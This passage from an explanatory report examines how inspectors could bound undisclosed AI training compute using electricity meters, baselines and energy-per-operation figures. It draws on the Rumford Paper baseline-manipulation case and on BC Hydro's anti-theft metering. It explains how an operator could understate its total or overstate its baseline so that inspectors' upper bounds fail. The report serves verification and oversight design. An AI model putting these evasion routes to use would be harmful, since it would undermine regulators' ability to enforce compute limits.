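The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the reference, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would soon notice that mistake. Other errors in the reference made the detector miss training without raising any false alarms, so a detector that raises no alarms may be faulty. Running known training is a useful test, though Kimpson found that a faulty detector can recognise obvious training and still miss less obvious cases.

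Detectors that learn from examples of training can also fail on unfamiliar work. Kimpson tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. When the chip was reading users' prompts, one classifier labelled every window as training. The other did so in only 2.4% of windows, but missed one of the training runs entirely. An inspector could not have known in advance, from the classifiers themselves, which one to trust.

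The probes in both H200 studies respond only to changes in current, and the classifiers don't use the signal's overall strength. Together they can recognise patterns but can't measure the total energy that an inspector needs to calculate beta, so a site would need a separate energy meter.

An inspector with a reliable detector could still bound undisclosed compute by bounding the time spent on it, without knowing the energy per operation. Suppose a detector monitored an A100 for a month and signalled an alarm for 2% of that time. If it never missed undeclared work, the chip could have run such work for at most 2% of the month. Even if the chip did that work at its 8-bit peak, the total would be only 4% of its 16-bit capacity for the month, less than the 5.9% that Kimpson and colleagues reached with all their extra conditions.

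But Kimpson tested the detector on one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A commercial laboratory serves many larger models to users whose requests change through the day. The reference would have to cover all of that work before the lack of an alarm could count as evidence that no undeclared work was running.

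## Who controls the meter, the baseline and the scaling figures

The limits that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for the A100 assume that nobody has altered the meter's readings and that the operator ran the work it declared. At an actual site, the operator may supply the readings, the declaration and most of what the inspector knows about the chips. A wrong figure can invalidate one bound and leave the other intact, so the inspector needs to know which figures came from someone other than the operator.

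### Which bound fails

The bounds on undisclosed compute depend on the metered total, the baseline and the energy per operation. For the 50 MW site, which used 36 GWh in a month, a baseline of 24–34 GWh and 1–4 picojoules (pJ) per operation gave a lower bound of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations and an upper bound of 4.3 × 10²⁵. The table assumes that the site executed 4 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations, which is within this range, and shows how one wrong figure changes the bounds.

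| Error | Lower bound | Upper bound | Bound that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | Neither |
| Total understated by 3 GWh | 0 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | Upper |
| Baseline overstated by 3 GWh | 0 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | Upper |
| Energy per operation overstated twofold | 9 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Upper |

An understated total lowers both bounds. The lower bound remains true, since the site did execute more than zero undeclared operations, but it no longer shows that any operations went undeclared. The upper bound becomes false, and an inspector who relied on it would certify that the site executed fewer than 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations when it had executed 4 × 10²⁵.

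Overstating the baseline has the same effect as understating the total by the same amount, because the calculation uses only the difference between the two. A perfect meter therefore doesn't help if the operator can overstate the energy used by the declared work. The energy-per-operation figure scales the residual instead of shifting it, so doubling that figure halves both bounds but can't bring the lower one to zero.

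Errors in the other direction can push the lower bound above the true value. If the site had executed only 2 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations, overstating the total or understating the baseline by 3 GWh would raise the lower bound to 4.5 × 10²⁴. The inspector would then accuse the operator of hiding more than twice as much as it had. Halving the figure for energy per operation would raise the lower bound to 3.6 × 10²⁴. An operator has little reason to make these mistakes, but an outsider who estimates a site's cooling or the efficiency of its chips can easily make them.

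Kimpson and colleagues use a one-sided test, which raises an alarm only when the total is higher than honest work could explain. They test only that side because hidden work can only add energy, but this means that an understated total never raises an alarm. The inspector can also check whether the total is too low. The declared work and the building must have used at least 24 GWh, so if the reported total were lower, at least one of the figures would have to be wrong.

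The upper bound depends on the lowest plausible baseline, so an inspector certifying a limit needs evidence that the declared work used at least a certain amount of energy. Cryptographic protocols known as proof of useful work could help. Kimpson and colleagues point out that these protocols give only a lower bound on the declared work. A lower bound is enough here, because multiplying it by the least energy per operation gives a safe minimum for that part of the baseline.

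### What X supplied and what an AI operator would supply

Bonfils and Becker relied on X only for usage figures, which they used to scale about 75 hours of scripted browsing and posting to a yearly total for the whole platform.

| Figure | Source in the X study | Source at an AI facility without outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Measured total | The researchers' proxy | The operator's report of its electricity use |
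| Baseline | The researchers' visits to Mastodon | The operator's declared workload |
| Scaling figures | X's usage figures and a published energy coefficient | The operator's account of its chips and number formats |

X's browsing estimate is proportional to the minutes of use that X reported. If X had exaggerated these by a third, the estimate would be a third too high and might no longer be a lower bound. A company that sells advertising has a reason to report high usage, while a company trying to show that it stayed below a compute limit has the opposite incentive. Relying on the operator's own figures is therefore riskiest for the lower bound in the X study and for the upper bound at an AI facility.

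X also controlled the pages it sent, so the proxy wasn't fully independent of X. But Bonfils and Becker could repeat the visits, inspect each request and publish their code for others to run. An outsider can't check a declared workload in this way, because the operator keeps the job records.

### Why idle power is not a known quantity

Kimpson and colleagues reject the shortcut of having an inspector measure a site's idle power once and subtract it from every later reading. Their reason is that the operator controls the fans, clock speeds and idle states that determine how much power the equipment draws when it isn't computing.

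The A100's idle power fell from 96.2 watts, its highest idle reading, to 76.5 over five consecutive readings as the card settled after heavy work. A power meter doesn't show which idle state a card is in. If an inspector recorded 96.2 watts as the baseline and the card later idled at 62.9, its lowest reading, subtracting the baseline would remove 33.3 watts too much. At 0.51 pJ per operation, 33.3 watts is enough for 65 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of the card's peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

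They therefore use the whole range throughout the calculation. Using the median reading for each idle state would have narrowed the range from 33.3 to 23.9 watts, but they kept the extremes because an operator could leave a card in any of these states.

Testing more cards in a laboratory wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. An inspector can learn about the operator's run by rerunning the declared work and measuring its energy, because the work is the same, but idle power depends on what the operator does during the measurement. A laboratory test can establish the range of idle power but not where in that range a particular card was at a given time. To narrow the uncertainty, the inspector needs a reading from the site or an agreement on which idle states the operator may use.

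Cooling creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an inspector finds that cooling, conversion and lighting at the 50 MW site took 7.2 GWh in July, and subtracts the same amount in January, when they took only 5 GWh. The upper bound would then be 2.2 GWh too low, even if the operator had reported every figure honestly. At 1 pJ per operation, 2.2 GWh is enough for 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, not far below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

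### How a paper mill influenced its own baseline

Electricity markets have long used baselines that depend on the party being measured. In demand response, a grid operator pays large customers to use less electricity when demand is high. Nobody can meter the electricity a customer would otherwise have used, so the operator estimates it from past readings. It then subtracts the customer's actual use and pays for the difference.

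The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, investigated how several customers took part in a New England programme that let them offer to use less electricity. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), from one of these cases, explains how the programme set baselines. The grid operator calculated a new customer's baseline from its average hourly load over the first five business days. It then updated the baseline with each day's readings, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

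Rumford Paper Company ran a mill in Maine that used about 95 MW day and night, nearly all of it normally supplied by the mill's own generator. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the company followed a consultant's plan to run the generator at lower power during programme hours for five days in July 2007, while the grid operator was setting the mill's baseline. FERC's enforcement staff found that Rumford cut its generation by about 30–40 MW and bought replacement electricity from the grid, at an extra cost of $120,000.

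Rumford then returned to normal operation, and its grid purchases fell back to their usual level, which looked like a reduction in use against the baseline. On every working day until early February 2008, the company offered to reduce its load, nearly always at the minimum price. The grid operator nearly always accepted, so the baseline hardly changed. Rumford acknowledged that these offers never led it to use less electricity.

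Electricity customers in New England paid $3.3 million for the supposed reductions, of which Rumford received $2.8 million. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the company had knowingly misrepresented its typical load and broken the rule against market manipulation. In the settlement, Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that its conduct was fraud. It agreed to a $10 million civil penalty and to give up the $2.8 million. Because the company was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million to settle both, and ordered that $2.8 million of it be returned to customers.

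The mill did draw more from the grid on those five days, and nobody found anything wrong with the meter. The error was treating those days as typical. FERC commented that "even rigorous measurement and verification programs may not stop deceptive conduct".

At an AI facility, the inspector subtracts the baseline from the metered total, the reverse of the calculation in the New England programme. A high baseline benefits the metered party in both cases, because it increased the payments to Rumford and would reduce the energy that an AI operator had to explain. An inspector could avoid two weaknesses of the New England programme, whose rules let the customer know in advance which days would set its baseline and then allowed that baseline to stand for months.

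### Making the meters add up

A reading from Rumford's generator would have exposed the problem. The mill's consumption was what it bought from the grid plus what it generated, minus any electricity it sold. During the baseline days, the mill generated less and bought more by the same amount, so its consumption did not change. Afterwards it generated more and bought less, which looked like a reduction in consumption.

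BC Hydro used this kind of check, called an energy balance, on its grid. If the meter readings below a point, plus losses, don't add up to the reading above it, either a meter is wrong or something is drawing unmetered power.

Suppose the operator's own meters at the 50 MW site show 40 MW going to IT equipment, 7 MW to cooling and 1 MW to lighting and offices, and the inspector allows 1 MW for conversion losses. These add up to 49 MW. If the utility's meter at the site connection reads 50 MW, 1 MW is unexplained, or 0.72 GWh over a 30-day month. At 1 pJ per operation, that would be enough energy for 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

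The balance therefore protects the measured total. It can also improve part of the baseline, because a separate meter on the cooling system replaces an assumption with a reading. But it doesn't check what the machines were doing. If the 40 MW reading is accurate but the operator says all of it served chatbot users when half went to training, the meter readings still add up. Parshall makes the same point about the power grid, where a load with its own meter appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out.

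The utility's meter usually gives the most independent reading available, because the utility bills from it and would lose money if it read low. A site that generates its own power also needs meters on its generators. In the United States, an inspector can compare those meters with the monthly generation figures that power plants report to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency.

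#### A test on a university campus

Parshall tested an energy balance on part of the electricity network at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to see whether existing meters could register a 26 kW load switching on, about what 16 H100s draw with their cooling. Parshall took the power entering through two substation transformers and subtracted the readings of the meters below them and a constant of about 77 kW, mostly for transformer losses. Parshall fitted the calculation to one week in March 2025 and tested it on two other weeks, one in March and one in July.

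The remaining noise was 3.6–5.3 kW, so a 26 kW step was 5 to 7 times the noise. The main substation meter alone was much less useful, because the campus's ordinary load jumped by 30–53 kW about once a day.

Comparing the 26 kW step with noise makes the result look stronger than it is, because a detector must also distinguish the step from the largest ordinary jumps. With readings averaged over one or two minutes, the balance still left a jump of 19–24 kW about once a day, and the step was only 1.1–1.3 times as large. With eight-second averages, the daily jump was 47–51 kW, about twice the size of the step. An inspector using this method at many sites would need further evidence before treating a single jump as suspicious.

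The sums also worked only after Parshall multiplied the readings from one board, which carried solar power and other equipment, by 0.58. Without this factor, the unexplained power swung by about 30 kW in either direction, more than the load the test was meant to detect. Parshall chose this scaling figure because it made the readings fit, but couldn't explain it. An inspector at a contested site would need a physical reason for it.

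The 77 kW constant includes any steady load that no meter recorded. The balance can therefore show changes in unmetered power but not its level, which is needed to bound a month's computation.

Measuring the level of energy use requires accurate meters, whereas noticing a change only requires consistent ones. Two of the Caltech meters, on either side of a transformer, agreed to within about 0.02% of the load once Parshall had corrected for fixed differences between them, much closer than their rated accuracy of 0.5%. But both could still be wrong by the same proportion. Parshall puts the rated error at 1–1.5% when the equipment that feeds the meters is included. On 36 GWh this is at most 0.54 GWh, while the baseline in the example was uncertain by 10 GWh. A better meter would therefore do little to narrow the bounds on undisclosed compute.

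The Caltech test also assumed that none of the meter readings were falsified. The campus meters took a reading every second. On an ordinary utility line, the balance would have to combine readings from hundreds or thousands of customer meters, which record every 15 minutes or every hour and whose clocks may not be synchronised. Nobody has published a measurement of the noise in such a balance.

#### Electricity theft in British Columbia

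In its fact sheet *Smart Metering program*, BC Hydro credits its smart meters with an 80% cut in electricity theft. It also lists other measures, including an inventory of the distribution system, data analysis and more field inspections, so energy balancing may not account for the whole cut.

Much of the reduction came before the utility could balance whole feeders, the lines that carry electricity from a substation to a neighbourhood. BC Hydro told its regulator in *Smart Metering & Infrastructure Program Quarterly Update Report No. 20* (2015) that theft had been declining since 2012. Partly for this reason, it dropped a plan for 30,000 dedicated measurement points in October 2014 and settled on 9,000, mostly using equipment already on the grid. This cut the programme's capital spending by about $32 million. BC Hydro (2016) describes introducing feeder balancing as work for the financial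 year that began in April 2015. Parshall concludes that feeder balancing accounts for little of the early reduction, which came from the smart meters themselves and from analysis of meter and transformer data.

The 80% is also measured against a baseline, the 850 GWh a year that BC Hydro estimated it had been losing to theft. Parshall notes that an opposition politician disputed the utility's figures at the time. The 850 GWh was about a seventh of the 5,900 GWh a year that BC Hydro recorded as line losses and its own use. As at a data centre, the estimate depended on subtracting a quantity that nobody had measured exactly, so a modest error in estimating ordinary losses could have changed the theft estimate considerably.

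A gap in the balance also narrowed the search only to a stretch of line, because BC Hydro had about six measurement points per feeder, with an average of 1,300 customer meters below each one. Investigators still had to visit to confirm the theft. Parshall found no public filing that gives the smallest gap the system could detect.

### What the disclosure rules provide

To use these methods, an outsider needs a trusted reading of the site's total electricity use and a verified declaration of its workload. No disclosure rule in Europe or the United States currently gives the public either.

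Since the EU began regulating data centres' energy use in 2023, operators have had to submit figures for energy, water and other measures. The European Commission publishes these figures only in aggregate, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). A 2024 regulation classifies the figures for individual sites as confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, reported that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had drafted the confidentiality clause. The Commission denied copying the lobbyists' text word for word.

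According to DigiconAsia, the Commission argues that publishing figures for each site could discourage operators from reporting at all, although the law requires them to. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to remove the clause. The Journal reports that operators must separately make energy information public at national level, but that Ireland missed the first two rounds of reporting.

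An outsider therefore gets neither an energy reading for a site nor a checked workload. The Commission receives an energy figure for each site, but no workload. Because the operator submits that figure, the Commission would have to compare it with the utility's records before trusting it.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the compute and time used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. A regulator can therefore obtain the training compute a provider declares for a model, but it doesn't get a meter reading from the data centre, and nobody has to check the declared figure first.

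The energy figure may not provide an independent check either. If a provider doesn't know how much energy a model used, the Act allows it to estimate this from the compute. A regulator who divided that estimate by the energy per operation would get back the provider's own compute figure, even if that figure were wrong.

Honest declarations can also be too imprecise. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the 30% error that the Commission accepts would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU threshold. At 2.2 pJ per operation, the estimate for Grok 4, that is about 7 GWh. An inspector who used the declaration as a baseline would have to allow for an error of that size.

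The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) did not design its surveys to identify individual data centres, and they don't give outsiders a site's meter reading or workload. Parshall found that the EIA's 2018 survey of commercial buildings has no category for data centres, so any stand-alone one in the sample would have been classed as another type, probably "other". But the survey records data-centre rooms inside other buildings, and the EIA estimates from it that 116,000 buildings have one. A separate annual census of utilities counts data centres as commercial customers, along with shops and offices.

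Utilities have the site readings. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which can record electricity use every hour or every 15 minutes, often enough to calculate a month's total. Parshall notes that American law protects commercial customers' data less than households', and that officials may be able to obtain it with an administrative warrant. A regulator with that power could get a more trustworthy total from the utility than from the operator, but would still get no information about the workload.

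In September 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Auditors might be able to verify declared workloads if they could see job records, and to confirm a site's total energy use if they could see utility bills. The accord does not currently give outsiders access to either, and it is not yet settled whether the auditors will have that access or publish what they find.

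*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers three proposed ways to supply the missing evidence: sensors that estimate compute from outside the chips, rerunning parts of a declared workload, and programmes for whistleblowers. Sensors would help with the measured total and reruns with the baseline. The operator's staff know what the computation was for, so whistleblowers might provide evidence of its purpose that neither sensors nor reruns can.

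Mechanisms built into the chips could address the scaling figures by recording the number of operations directly. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that such mechanisms could let outsiders verify a company's reported training compute, but need further research. Kimpson and colleagues add that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's own counters don't exist yet. A separate power meter is closer to practical use, since inspectors could fit one to an existing data centre and physically secure it. This would give them a trusted energy total, but they would still depend on the operator for the workload figure to subtract from it.
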